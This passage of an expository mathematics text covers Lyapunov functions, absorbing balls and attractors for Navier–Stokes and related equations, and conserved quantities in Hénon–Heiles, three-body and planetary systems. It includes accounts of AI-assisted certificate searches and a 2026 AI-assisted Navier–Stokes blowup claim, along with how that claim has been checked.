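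The obstruction lies far from the origin, so restricting the system to a bounded region can remove it. Peet proved that polynomial Lyapunov functions exist on bounded regions for polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the equilibrium, as Ahmadi and Parrilo recount in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013). Without exponential convergence, such a function may not exist even on a bounded region. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a two-variable system of degree seven that has none on any neighbourhood of the origin.

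### Certificates proposed by AI

A sum-of-squares search covers only polynomials of a degree fixed in advance. A neural network can generate candidate functions of other kinds, and wrong candidates do little harm if a reliable checker catches them.

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to produce a Lyapunov function from a system's equations. Few solved examples existed, so they generated their own by picking a random function V and then building a system ẋ = f(x) along whose solutions V never increases. To build f, they rescaled the components of −∇V at random and added motion at right angles to ∇V, because using f = −∇V would have reduced the task to integration.

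The best model from Alfarano and colleagues found a valid Lyapunov function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 0.7% for their own sum-of-squares program and 2.1% for the best earlier neural tool. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so it is unclear how many solvable ones the model missed. The researchers checked polynomial answers with a sum-of-squares solver, and the others with numerical tests and an SMT solver, which searches for a state that violates an inequality and can sometimes prove that none exists. The SMT solver's guarantee covered only a chosen ball around the origin.

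In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) use a small language model to propose only the terms of V, such as x₁² or x₁e^(x₁), and fit the coefficients at sampled states by convex optimisation. This produced accepted functions for 326 of 600 synthetic systems, compared with 141 for the 2024 transformer. When they kept the transformer's terms but refitted its coefficients, the number of accepted functions rose to 263. So about two-thirds of the improvement can come from fitting the coefficients by optimisation instead of having the network generate them.

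The new method's lead over sum-of-squares software is smaller. On the 400 polynomial systems in the set, the standard package SOSTOOLS solved 174 and the new method solved 218. On 109 systems from the control literature, SOSTOOLS solved 68 and the new method solved 92. Some of these systems are easy. For one, Fu and colleagues present x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ as a discovery, but x₁² + x₂² also works and takes one line to check. Their acceptance test mixes formal verification with dense sampling and numerical searches for violations, so an accepted function isn't necessarily proven.

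*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate, which the software turns into a list of inequalities that no later step may weaken. SMT solvers try most of them first. The rest go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. A language model writes the Lean proofs and repairs those that fail. The system verified 81 of 105 test problems, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean.

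In one problem, a controller had to keep the state inside a disc, and the condition on the boundary involved a cosine. Two solvers could not handle cosines, a third required bounded variables, which the problem did not have, and a fourth ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. But SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 inequalities behind the 81 certificates, so most of those results also depend on the solvers being free of bugs.

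Cao and colleagues also rechecked the output of five earlier tools. The tools had certified, by their own standards, 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them could attempt. Only 11 of those certificates passed when the inequalities had to hold exactly. Some methods leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept a small numerical tolerance, so their certificates may not prove the original claim.

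Language models have also helped to show that certain certificates do not exist. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved a conjecture about stable systems in which every term has the same degree. The conjecture held that each has a polynomial Lyapunov function of the same kind. Their counterexample is cubic, with integer coefficients. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, it reads

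r' = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ)

θ' = r²

As a trajectory circles the origin, its distance from the origin grows about 31-fold over one quarter-turn and shrinks about 700-fold over the next. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) satisfies H' = −2r²H, which proves that every trajectory converges to the origin.

To rule out polynomials, suppose that P is a positive polynomial whose terms all have degree 2N. Let p(θ) be its values on the unit circle, and let g = (dp/dθ)/(2Np). P never increases along trajectories only if w = 1 − 5cos 2θ − g is nonnegative at every angle. Since w would then be nonnegative with average 1, its Fourier coefficient at the frequency of cos 2θ would have absolute value at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the same coefficient of g has absolute value below 1, whatever the degree of P. The two coefficients must add up to a number with absolute value 5/2, which is impossible because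 their sum has absolute value below 2.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the counterexample and drafted the arguments. Liu and Fitzsimmons verified them independently and published a Lean proof of the main theorem, written with the help of another OpenAI system. They also gave an explicit ratio of polynomials that is a Lyapunov function for the same equations.

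## Absorbing balls and global attractors in partial differential equations

A partial differential equation describes how a field changes, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point of a container. The state at any moment is a function, which takes infinitely many numbers to specify. Energy arguments like the one behind the Lorenz ball still work for many of these equations, but a bound on the energy restricts the state much less than it does in the Lorenz system.

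### Several measures of size

In finitely many dimensions, a bound in one norm implies a bound in every other. If each of n numbers has absolute value at most R, the vector they form has Euclidean length at most √n·R. This bound goes to infinity as n grows.

The usual measure of the size of a field u is its L² norm ‖u‖, where ‖u‖² is the integral of |u|² over the region. If u is the velocity of a fluid with density 1, the kinetic energy is ‖u‖²/2. A bound on ‖u‖ does not limit two other measures, the highest speed and the gradient norm ‖∇u‖, which is large when the velocity changes sharply from place to place. For example, suppose fluid moves at speed 1/w inside a blob of width w and is at rest elsewhere. In three dimensions, ‖u‖² is then about w³ × 1/w² = w, so as the blob shrinks, its energy goes to zero while its speed goes to infinity.

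Closed balls in infinite-dimensional spaces are also not compact, and the standard theorem on global attractors requires a compact absorbing set. For example, the functions sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x, ... on the interval from 0 to 2π all have norm √π, and any two of them are √(2π) apart. The sequence lies in one ball, but no subsequence converges. An absorbing ball is therefore not enough to prove that a global attractor exists.

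### The energy bound in two dimensions

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

u' + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, ∇·u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, p the pressure and f an applied force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own momentum, and the second equation keeps the density constant. We assume that the domain is a square of side L whose opposite edges are joined, that f is steady, and that f and u both have zero average over the square.

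To find how the energy changes, multiply the first equation by u and integrate over the square. The nonlinear term contributes the integral of u·∇(|u|²/2). Integration by parts turns this into an integral containing ∇·u, which is zero. The pressure term vanishes for the same reason. This is the same energy preservation that removed xyz from the Lorenz calculation, and it leaves

½ d‖u‖²/dt + ν‖∇u‖² = ∫f·u

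Poincaré's inequality now relates the two norms. A field with zero average must vary across the square, and the most gradual variation possible is one full wave per side, so ‖∇u‖² ≥ λ₁‖u‖² with λ₁ = (2π/L)². The right-hand side is at most ‖f‖‖u‖, which in turn is at most νλ₁‖u‖²/2 + ‖f‖²/(2νλ₁). Putting these together,

d‖u‖²/dt + νλ₁‖u‖² ≤ ‖f‖²/(νλ₁)

and therefore

‖u(t)‖² ≤ ‖u(0)‖²e^(−νλ₁t) + (‖f‖/(νλ₁))²

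The ball of radius ‖f‖/(νλ₁) is invariant, and any slightly larger ball is absorbing.

No smaller radius works for every force. Let f point along the x-axis with strength F sin(2πy/L). Then u = f/(νλ₁) is a steady solution. Each fluid parcel moves along a line on which the velocity is constant, so (u·∇)u = 0, and viscosity exactly balances the force. This solution lies on the surface of the ball.

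For a square metre of water, ν is about 10⁻⁶ m²/s and 1/(νλ₁) is about seven hours. A force that accelerates the water at a typical 0.001 m/s², a ten-thousandth of gravity, gives a limit of 25 m/s on the root-mean-square speed. A real layer of water would never get near that speed, because friction with the bottom would slow it and the motion would become three-dimensional. The limit also requires the zero-average condition, because a force with a nonzero average would accelerate the fluid as a whole forever, with nothing in the periodic square to resist the drift. If the fluid is instead bounded by walls to which it sticks, the condition is unnecessary, since Poincaré's inequality then holds whatever the average.

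### From an absorbing ball to an attractor

A second bound, on ‖∇u‖, supplies the missing compactness. In two dimensions, the nonlinear term carries vorticity, the local rate of spin, from place to place without changing its strength. For a periodic flow, ‖∇u‖ equals the norm of the vorticity, so the nonlinear term drops out of this calculation too. Multiplying the equation by −Δu and integrating gives

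d‖∇u‖²/dt + νλ₁‖∇u‖² ≤ ‖f‖²/ν

so ‖∇u‖ eventually stays near or below ‖f‖/(ν√λ₁). A starting velocity can have finite energy and an infinite gradient norm, but the energy equation limits the integral of ‖∇u‖² over any stretch of time. The gradient norm must therefore be finite at some moment soon after the start, and from then on the second inequality applies.

This gives compactness because the short waves in u contribute little to its norm. If ‖∇u‖ ≤ M, the waves with wavenumber above K have a combined norm of at most M/K. With M = ‖f‖/(ν√λ₁) and K = 100√λ₁, that is 1% of the radius of the energy ball. About 31,400 numbers describe all the remaining waves, so they determine every state in the set to within 1% of that radius. Greater accuracy requires more numbers, but always finitely many. A closed set with this property is compact. Olga Ladyzhenskaya used this compactness in 1972 to prove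 that the two-dimensional equations have a global attractor.

Walls make the second step harder because they generate vorticity, and the nonlinear term no longer cancels in the gradient calculation. An inequality that holds in two dimensions still bounds this term, but the resulting absorbing ball has a much larger radius.

### How many dimensions the attractor has

The Grashof number measures the strength of the force relative to viscosity:

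G = ‖f‖/(ν²λ₁)

In terms of G, the energy ball has radius νG and the gradient bound is ν√λ₁·G. Ciprian Foias and Roger Temam proved in 1979 that the attractor has finite dimension. The usual method for estimating its dimension extends the idea of volume contraction in the Lorenz system.

As a tiny n-dimensional block of nearby states moves, viscosity shrinks its volume at a rate of at least cνλ₁n², where c is a constant, because a block with many independent directions must include some with short wavelengths, which viscosity damps quickly. Velocity gradients can stretch the block, but part of the viscous damping offsets some of this stretching. The remaining stretching rate is at most a constant times ‖∇u‖²/ν, whose long-run average is at most a constant times νλ₁G². The volume therefore shrinks on average once n exceeds some constant times G, and the dimension of the attractor cannot exceed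 that n.

This estimate also covers a region with walls. For the periodic square, Constantin, Foias and Temam used the vorticity bound in 1988 to lower it to a constant times

G^(2/3)(1 + ln G)^(1/3)

Liu proved in 1993 that certain forces produce attractors whose dimension grows at least like G^(2/3), so only the logarithmic factor in the upper bound could still be improved. For the square metre of water, G is about 25 million and the upper bound is about 230,000 times the unknown constant.

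The motion can be simple even when G is large. Marchioro showed in 1986 that if the force has only the longest wavelength that fits in the square, as in the steady example above, every trajectory converges to one steady flow, however strong the force. The attractor is then a single point with dimension zero, although the upper bound on its dimension grows without limit as G increases.

If the attractor has dimension d, almost any choice of more than 2d linear measurements distinguishes every state on it, a result that goes back to Mañé. The theorem does not give equations for those measurements, and two states with almost identical measurements can be much further apart than their measurements are. It also applies only on the attractor, which a trajectory may approach without ever reaching. Motion on a low-dimensional attractor can still be unpredictable, as the Lorenz attractor shows.

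Foias and Prodi proved in 1967 that if enough of the long waves of two solutions under the same force converge, the short waves converge as well. Later work put the number of long waves needed for the periodic square at a constant times G. An observer can therefore recover the fine detail of a flow from coarse data, but only by feeding measurements into the model continuously, since one snapshot of the long waves is not enough.

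### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation

For some equations the energy calculation alone gives no bound. One example is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts and thin liquid films:

u' = −u_xx − u_xxxx − uu_x

The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to position x, and u is periodic over a length L with zero average. Without the nonlinear term, a wave with wavenumber k grows at the rate k² − k⁴, so waves with k below 1 gain energy and shorter waves lose it. With L = 100, waves of fifteen different wavelengths grow.

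The nonlinear term does no work here either, so

½ d‖u‖²/dt = ‖u_x‖² − ‖u_xx‖²

which is positive whenever long waves dominate. In simulations, the nonlinear term keeps the motion bounded by moving energy from long waves to short ones, which then lose it. The energy equation contains no trace of this transfer.

The proof uses the same idea as the Lorenz ball and measures distance from a different centre. Choose a fixed function φ and let w = u − φ. The rate of change of ½‖w‖² is then

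‖w_x‖² − ‖w_xx‖² − ½∫φ_x w² − ∫w(φ_xx + φ_xxxx + φφ_x)

The third term acts as friction wherever φ slopes upwards. Since k² − k⁴ is never more than 1/4, an upward slope greater than 1/2 is enough to damp every wave. But φ is periodic, so it must also slope downwards somewhere, and there the third term adds energy. Nicolaenko, Scheurer and Temam (1985) considered only solutions that are antisymmetric about x = 0. They placed the steep descent around x = 0, where the harmful term is small because such solutions are always zero at that point. For solutions without that symmetry, later proofs shift φ along the x-axis and use the distance from the solution to the nearest shifted copy.

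This method cannot give a small ball. A sawtooth that climbs with slope 1/2 over nearly the whole length has norm L^(3/2)/(4√3). Since u = 0 is an equilibrium, any absorbing ball centred on the sawtooth must contain 0, so its radius must be at least the sawtooth's norm.

The radius in the 1985 proof grew like L^(5/2). Collet, Eckmann, Epstein and Stubbe lowered the exponent to 8/5 in 1993. Bronski and Gambill lowered it to 3/2 in 2006 and showed that, for a large class of functions φ, this argument cannot give a lower exponent. Giacomelli and Otto had already proved a bound very slightly below L^(3/2) in 2005 with a different argument, which treats the equation as a perturbation of a simpler one.

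In simulations ‖u‖ grows only like L^(1/2), because distant parts of a long domain behave almost independently and their energies add up. Lengthening the domain from 100 to 10,000 makes the simulated norm ten times larger, while the 1985 bound grows 100,000-fold, the 1993 bound about 1,600-fold and the 2006 bound 1,000-fold. Otto's 2009 bound is closer to the simulated growth, rising barely faster than L^(5/6), but it limits the long-run average size of u, not its size at every late time.

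### Three dimensions

The energy calculation for the Navier–Stokes equations is the same in three dimensions as in two. Jean Leray showed in 1934 that the equations always have weak solutions, which satisfy them in an averaged sense even where the velocity is not smooth. Leray's solutions also obey the corresponding energy inequality, so in a periodic box they end up near or inside the ball of radius ‖f‖/(νλ₁). *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* gives a machine-checked proof that such solutions exist, but does not claim that they are smooth or unique.

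The gradient bound fails in three dimensions. A flow can stretch a vortex along its axis, making it thinner and faster-spinning, so the nonlinear term can create vorticity. With no force, the standard estimate for y = ‖∇u‖² is y' ≤ Cy³/ν³, where C is a constant. A quantity growing at that maximum rate becomes infinite at time ν³/(2Cy(0)²), so the estimate guarantees smoothness only up to then.

Uniqueness can also fail. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* recounts how Albritton, Brué and Colombo constructed two different flows that start from rest under the same force and both satisfy an energy inequality. The force is singular at the initial time. The standard attractor theorem does not apply when the same initial state can lead to more than one solution, but the energy bound still holds for each flow.

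Mathematicians had also long known that the energy calculation could not settle whether solutions stay smooth. Terence Tao constructed an averaged version of the Navier–Stokes equations that keeps the energy cancellation but has a solution that becomes singular in finite time. Any proof of smoothness for the original equations would therefore have to use a property that the averaged version lacks.

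A computer model with finitely many waves cannot become singular in this way. If it includes all waves up to wavenumber K, its highest speed is at most a constant times K^(3/2)‖u‖, so the energy bound also limits the speed. But doubling K multiplies this limit by about 2.8, so the argument gives no limit on the speed as K goes to infinity.

### The singularity claim of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a system of AI agents had constructed a flow that becomes singular. In the claimed theorem, which covers every positive viscosity, a fluid in three-dimensional space starts from rest under a smooth force that is zero outside a bounded region of space and time. The flow is smooth until time 1 and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. This would settle the prize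 problem, whose official formulation allows a counterexample with a smooth force.

Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and call whatever is left over in the equation the force. The difficulty is to make that leftover force smooth. In OpenAI's construction, fluid spirals into a vortex that becomes thinner and shorter as it spins faster. If τ is the time left before the singularity, its dimensions and typical speed scale as

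radius ~ τ^(1/2), length ~ τ^(1/2 − h), speed ~ τ^(−1/2 − h)

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The volume of the core is of order τ^(3/2 − h), and multiplying by the speed squared gives an energy of order τ^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero. With h = 0.005, a millionfold fall in the remaining time raises the speed about 1,070-fold and cuts the energy of the core about 810-fold. This is the shrinking blob again, but now as a solution of the equations.

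The vortex on its own would still need an infinite force in the ring-shaped zone where it meets the calmer fluid outside. To avoid this, the construction adds short bursts of fine ripples. Fluid moving outwards with extra spin and fluid moving inwards with too little both transport spin outwards, so the ripples can carry momentum even though they average to zero. The ripples draw energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, but that difference also tilts and compresses them until viscosity damps them out. Their average momentum transport cancels the part of the force that would become infinite, and an infinite series of smaller corrections removes the remaining singular parts.

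The energy inequality holds throughout. Because the force varies with time, the largest value of its norm over time replaces ‖f‖, but the calculation is otherwise unchanged. After time 1, a Leray weak solution can continue the flow, and its energy is still bounded. The energy bound is therefore true of this flow, but it does not limit how fast the fluid moves at any one point. OpenAI notes that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a singularity would mark the point where the equations stop describing the fluid.

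Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, build on the claimed solution to ask how rare singularity-producing forces are. They consider a fluid that starts from rest and any smooth force that keeps the flow smooth up to a chosen time. They find singularity-producing forces arbitrarily close to that force when the measure of distance gives little weight to fine detail. This fails for measures that give fine detail more weight, and they locate the exact threshold. If the original claim holds, whether staying close to a harmless force prevents a singularity depends on how distance is measured.

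### How far others have checked it

OpenAI published a formal proof in Lean together with the paper. According to the description of the *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, the main theorems state that for some smooth starting velocity and force, no smooth solution lasts forever; in unbounded space, the theorem excludes only solutions whose energy stays bounded. By standard results, a smooth solution in the periodic case exists for at least a short time, obeys the energy bound while it lasts, and can be continued as long as its speed stays bounded. If it cannot last forever, its speed must therefore become unbounded while its energy is finite.

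The formal proof does not verify the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found in October that the two do not correspond. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives examples of the differences. In a step about the difference between two solutions, the written proof bounds the pressure multiplied by the fourth power of a cutoff function, while the Lean proof uses its square and does not rely on a published result that the written proof cites.

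Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have worked through the written argument in two preprints. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) reconstructs the shrinking vortex, and *Part II* (2026) adds the ripples and corrections. Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but they give full proofs and simplify several steps. They also show that the integral of ‖∇u‖² up to the singularity is finite, so viscosity removes only a finite amount of energy even as the speed diverges. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after the claim, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize evaluation as "deliberately unhurried".

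A machine-checked theorem and an independent human reconstruction are strong evidence, and they are unlikely to share a mistake, but the result remains a claim until referees confirm it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that a singularity can form without any force. Their evidence is less complete. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day later that they had not yet released a numerical calculation on which the proof depends. Without a force, the energy of a smooth flow can only fall, so every ball around the state of rest is invariant as long as the flow stays smooth. If the new proof is correct, a fluid can reach infinite speed even while losing energy.

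## Conserved quantities that confine chaotic motion

The trapping regions in the earlier sections depend on friction or viscosity to pull distant states back. A conserved quantity H can confine a system that has neither, because each trajectory stays on the level set H = E where it started. That set may have several separate pieces, but a trajectory is continuous, so it stays in the piece where it started. If that piece is bounded, the trajectory stays bounded forever, however chaotic its motion.

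The check is again algebraic, with ∇H·f = 0 at every state in place of an inequality.

### The Hénon–Heiles well

In 1964 Michel Hénon and Carl Heiles asked whether stars in a galaxy obey a third conserved quantity besides energy and angular momentum. As Zotos (2014), in *Classifying orbits in the classical Hénon-Heiles Hamiltonian system*, recounts, they chose a potential simple enough to compute many orbits but complicated enough to make the orbits interesting. A particle of unit mass moves in the plane with potential energy

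V(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x²y − y³/3

and therefore obeys

x'' = −x − 2xy

y'' = −y − x² + y²

The total energy E = ½(x'² + y'²) + V is constant, because its rate of change is x'(x'' + ∂V/∂x) + y'(y'' + ∂V/∂y) and the equations of motion make both brackets zero.

Kinetic energy cannot be negative, so the particle can only be where V ≤ E. The potential has a local minimum of 0 at the origin and three saddle points, which act like mountain passes, at (0, 1) and (±√3/2, −1/2). (Zotos prints the last two with y = +1/2, a sign error.) V equals 1/6 at all three. It also factorises:

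V − 1/6 = (y + ½)(x² − (1 − y)²/3)

The right-hand side is zero on three straight lines, which form an equilateral triangle with the passes at its corners. Inside the triangle the first factor is positive and the second negative, so V is below 1/6. A particle that starts inside with E < 1/6 can never reach an edge, because V = 1/6 there. Its speed is at most √(2E), which is less than 0.58. So its position and velocity stay bounded forever.

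Confinement depends on the starting position as well as the energy. A particle released at rest at (0, 2) has energy −2/3, far below the threshold, but it starts beyond a pass and accelerates to infinity.

Zotos classified at least 50,000 orbits at each of several energies. Chaotic orbits first appeared at an energy of about 0.079. They made up more than half of the total above 0.14 and about 90% at 0.16, which is 96% of the threshold. The proof shows that all of these chaotic orbits stay inside the triangle.

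Confinement is no longer guaranteed at any energy above 1/6. A particle launched from the origin straight up the y-axis stays on the axis because the x-force there is zero. Along its path, V peaks at 1/6 at the pass, so the particle is still moving when it crosses, and the force beyond pushes it outward.

Most trajectories take much longer to escape. On the line y = 1 the potential is 1/6 + (3/2)x², so at E = 0.17 the gap is only 0.094 wide, while the triangle's sides are 1.73 long. Zotos (*An overview of the escape dynamics in the Hénon-Heiles Hamiltonian system*, 2017) found average escape times of more than 400 time units just above the threshold, where many regular orbits did not escape during the computation. At E = 0.30 every computed orbit escaped.

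### Zero-velocity surfaces and the Moon

In the restricted three-body problem, two massive bodies circle their common centre, and a third body too light to affect them moves under their gravity. We use axes that rotate with the two bodies, so that both stand still. We also choose units in which their separation, total mass and angular speed are all 1. Let μ be the smaller body's share of the mass, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from the third body to the larger and the smaller one. Define

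2Ω = x² + y² + 2(1 − μ)/r₁ + 2μ/r₂

The first two terms account for the centrifugal force. The rotation also produces a Coriolis force, but this acts at right angles to the velocity v and so does no work. The remaining forces are the gradient of Ω, so the quantity

C = 2Ω − v²

is constant. This is the Jacobi constant. Because v² cannot be negative, the body can only be where 2Ω ≥ C. The boundary 2Ω = C is called a zero-velocity curve in the plane and a zero-velocity surface in three dimensions.

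*Invariant manifolds in Hamiltonian systems with applications to the Earth-Moon system* (2021) gives two critical values of the Jacobi constant. Above C₁ ≈ 3.1883, a spacecraft near the Earth cannot reach the Moon. Between C₁ and C₂ ≈ 3.1722, it can pass between them through a gap around the Lagrange point L₁, an equilibrium between the two bodies, but it cannot leave their neighbourhood. Since the two values differ by 0.0161, a craft that passes through L₁ at less than about 130 m/s relative to the rotating axes cannot escape. *Order-chaos-order and invariant manifolds in the bounded planar Earth-Moon system* (2020) studies the mixture of regular and chaotic orbits inside this closed region.

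G. W. Hill applied the idea to the Moon itself in 1878, with the Sun and the Earth as the massive bodies. As Ligon (2025), in *Hill's Lunar Equations, Series, Convergence, Motion of the Perigee*, explains, Hill neglected the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit, the inclination of the Moon's orbit and the solar parallax, which amounts to moving the Sun infinitely far away while keeping its tidal pull. With r the distance from the Earth and x the distance along the line to the Sun, the conserved energy becomes

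½v² − 1/r − (3/2)x²

One unit of length is about 2.17 million km. The zero-velocity curve around the Earth opens when the conserved quantity reaches −2.163, with gaps 1.5 million km from the Earth, one towards the Sun and one away from it. Ligon's value for the Moon is −3.254, well below −2.163, so the Moon's curve is closed. It extends about 700,000 km from the Earth, but the Moon never goes much beyond 406,000 km. The Moon would have to move about 20% faster relative to the rotating axes to open the curve.

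This proves that Hill's model Moon can never escape. It does not rule out a collision with the Earth, because the allowed region includes it, and the speed has no upper bound as r approaches zero.

Some of Hill's simplifications matter more to the argument than others. There is still a Jacobi constant if the Moon's orbit is inclined or the Sun is at a finite distance. But it is not exactly conserved in the real system, because the Earth's orbit is slightly elliptical, so its distance from the Sun and its angular speed vary through the year, and because the other planets disturb the motion. *The three-body problem* (2015) adds that the restricted model leaves out tides and the Moon's own pull on the Earth. Hill's theorem therefore does not cover the real Moon, although the large margin makes escape implausible.

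### A budget for eccentricity and inclination

For several planets around a star, energy conservation is too weak to prevent collisions. Angular momentum gives a more useful bound. The *angular momentum deficit*, or AMD, is the difference between the angular momentum that the planets would have on circular orbits in a single plane, at the same average distances, and the angular momentum that they actually have. Laskar and Petit (2017), in *AMD-stability and the classification of planetary systems*, write it as

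AMD = Σ Λₖ(1 − √(1 − eₖ²) cos iₖ), with Λₖ = mₖ√(GMaₖ)

Here M is the star's mass, and planet k has mass mₖ, semi-major axis aₖ, eccentricity eₖ and inclination iₖ. Every term is zero or positive, and grows as the orbit becomes more elongated or tilted. If the sum is constant, one planet's term can grow only if another's falls, and no term can exceed the total.

The total angular momentum of an isolated system is exactly constant, but the AMD is conserved only in the secular approximation, which averages the planets' mutual pulls over their positions along their orbits. In the averaged equations each semi-major axis is fixed, so each Λₖ is fixed too. The AMD is the sum of the Λₖ minus the total angular momentum, so it is also constant. Laplace presented the basic result about semi-major axes in 1773, and Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, recounts that Euler and Lagrange had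 both got it wrong before him.

Laskar and Petit then ask for the smallest AMD that would let two neighbouring orbits touch. The inner orbit's farthest point must reach the outer orbit's nearest point:

a(1 + e) = a'(1 − e')

Primes denote the outer planet. Minimising the AMD under this condition gives a critical value that depends only on the ratios of the masses and semi-major axes. If the system's total AMD is below the critical value for every neighbouring pair, no two planets can collide in the averaged model, however the AMD is distributed among them.

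In one example, two planets orbit in the same plane at distances 1 and 2, and the outer one is √2 times as massive. The smallest angular momentum deficit (AMD) that allows a collision is the critical value, reached when both eccentricities are 1/3. If both start at 0.1, the AMD is only about 9% of the critical value. Even if all of it went to the inner planet, that planet's eccentricity could rise only to 0.17.

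Laskar and Petit applied the test to 131 known planetary systems. Most inclinations were unknown, so they assumed that inclination contributes as much to the AMD as eccentricity does, and doubled the value calculated from eccentricity alone. The test excluded all collisions in 48 systems. In another 22, it excluded collisions between planets but allowed the innermost planet to fall into the star. In the other 61, it could not exclude collisions between planets.

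The inner Solar System fails the test too, because the giant planets have a large AMD and the inner planets are small. Standard orbital data give a total AMD about 40 times the amount needed to raise Mercury's eccentricity to 1. Yet Laskar and Petit cite simulations in which the inner system has only about a 1% chance of becoming unstable over 5 billion years. Very little AMD passes from the giant planets to the inner ones, but the test must allow for all of it doing so, so failing the test shows only that a system needs closer study.

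Laskar and Petit only conjecture that passing the test ensures long-term stability in the real system, and they exclude resonances, where two planets' orbital periods are close to a simple ratio such as 2:1. Averaging over the planets' positions is invalid there because the same configurations keep recurring. *AMD-stability in presence of first order Mean Motion Resonances* (2017) tightens the limit for such pairs, and gives no coefficient for planets so close that the resonances overlap even when their orbits are circular.

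The approximation also fails during close encounters. In simulations in *Planetesimal-Driven Instabilities in Resonant Chains of Cold Neptunes and Their Dynamical Outcomes* (2026), the AMD rose by up to several orders of magnitude once a system became unstable. More recent work therefore often uses a stricter threshold that rules out close encounters as well as collisions. *ARDENT* (2025), a program that estimates which undetected planets a system could hold, applies this threshold first and runs a simulation only when the analytical tests are inconclusive.

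### Keeping the structure in a simulation

Numerical error can change a quantity that should be conserved. In the Hénon–Heiles system at E = 0.16, if the energy drifts upward by just over 4%, simulated trajectories can escape through the passes in the potential, which is impossible under the exact equations.

The simplest example is an oscillator with position q and momentum p, where q' = p and p' = −q, so q² + p² is constant. Euler's method takes steps of length h:

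new q = q + hp

new p = p − hq

Each step multiplies q² + p² by 1 + h². With h = 0.01 the energy is 2.7 times too large after 10,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations. Now compute the new p first and use it, instead of the old p, to update q. The energy still wobbles, but the quantity

q² + p² − hqp

stays exactly constant, and this keeps the energy within a band about 1% wide forever.

The second method is *symplectic*. For one position and one momentum, this means each step preserves the area of any patch of states, as the exact motion does. With more variables, each step preserves the sum of the patch's areas projected onto each position–momentum plane. A symplectic method almost exactly conserves a slightly altered energy, though usually not the true one. The two energies differ by an amount proportional to hᵏ, where h is the step size and k is the method's order. Benettin and Giorgilli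 proved in 1994 that, for smooth enough equations, this keeps the energy error small for a time that grows exponentially with 1/h. The theorem requires a fixed step and a solution that stays where the forces are well behaved, so close encounters between planets need special treatment.

Many symplectic methods, including the common leapfrog scheme, also conserve total angular momentum apart from rounding errors, but they do not make an individual chaotic trajectory predictable.

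Shorter calculations can keep energy nearly constant with an accurate non-symplectic method. Zotos used one with small steps, and in his 2014 study the energy stayed constant to better than one part in 10¹¹ over 10,000 time units. But the errors of such methods generally accumulate, and Mercury completes about 20 billion orbits in 5 billion years, so long planetary simulations usually use symplectic methods.

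### Why exact conservation is fragile

A conserved quantity's rate of change is exactly zero, which leaves no margin for errors in the equations. A small extra force can make the quantity drift for as long as the force acts.

We can still bound how soon an unmodelled force could let a particle escape. Suppose a force of size at most a acts on a Hénon–Heiles particle that starts inside the triangle with energy 0.16. The particle gains energy no faster than force times speed, which is at most 0.58a while it is confined. It must gain 1/150 to reach the escape threshold, so it stays inside the triangle for at least 0.0115/a time units. For a = 10⁻⁶ that is about 11,500 time units, after which the bound no longer guarantees confinement.

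Random forces also add energy on average, even when they push equally in all directions. In *Noise activates escapes in closed Hamiltonian systems*, Nieto, Seoane and Sanjuán (2021) started particles exactly at the threshold, where the noiseless equations still confine them. With noise of intensity 10⁻⁷, one chaotic orbit escaped after 275 time units and one regular orbit after 2,214. By their fitted formula, reducing the noise a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁹, would raise the average escape time only from about 9,000 to about 28,000.

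Friction can either maintain confinement or weaken it. Ordinary drag lowers the energy of a particle in the Hénon–Heiles well and so keeps it confined. Tidal friction transfers energy from the Earth's rotation to the Moon's orbit, widening the orbit by about 3.8 cm a year and slowly moving Hill's constant towards the value at which the zero-velocity curve opens.

A newly discovered planet adds a coupling to the system. Laskar and Petit point out that it also always increases the total angular momentum deficit (AMD), so a system that passed their stability test can fail it without any change in the planets already known.

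## Slow drift in systems without friction: KAM, Nekhoroshev and Arnold diffusion

The escape-time bound for the Hénon–Heiles particle assumed that an unmodelled force always pushes in the most harmful direction. But many disturbances keep changing direction, so most of their pushes cancel. In a system without friction, this cancellation can keep almost-conserved quantities near their starting values for far longer than the size of the disturbance suggests.

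### Actions and angles

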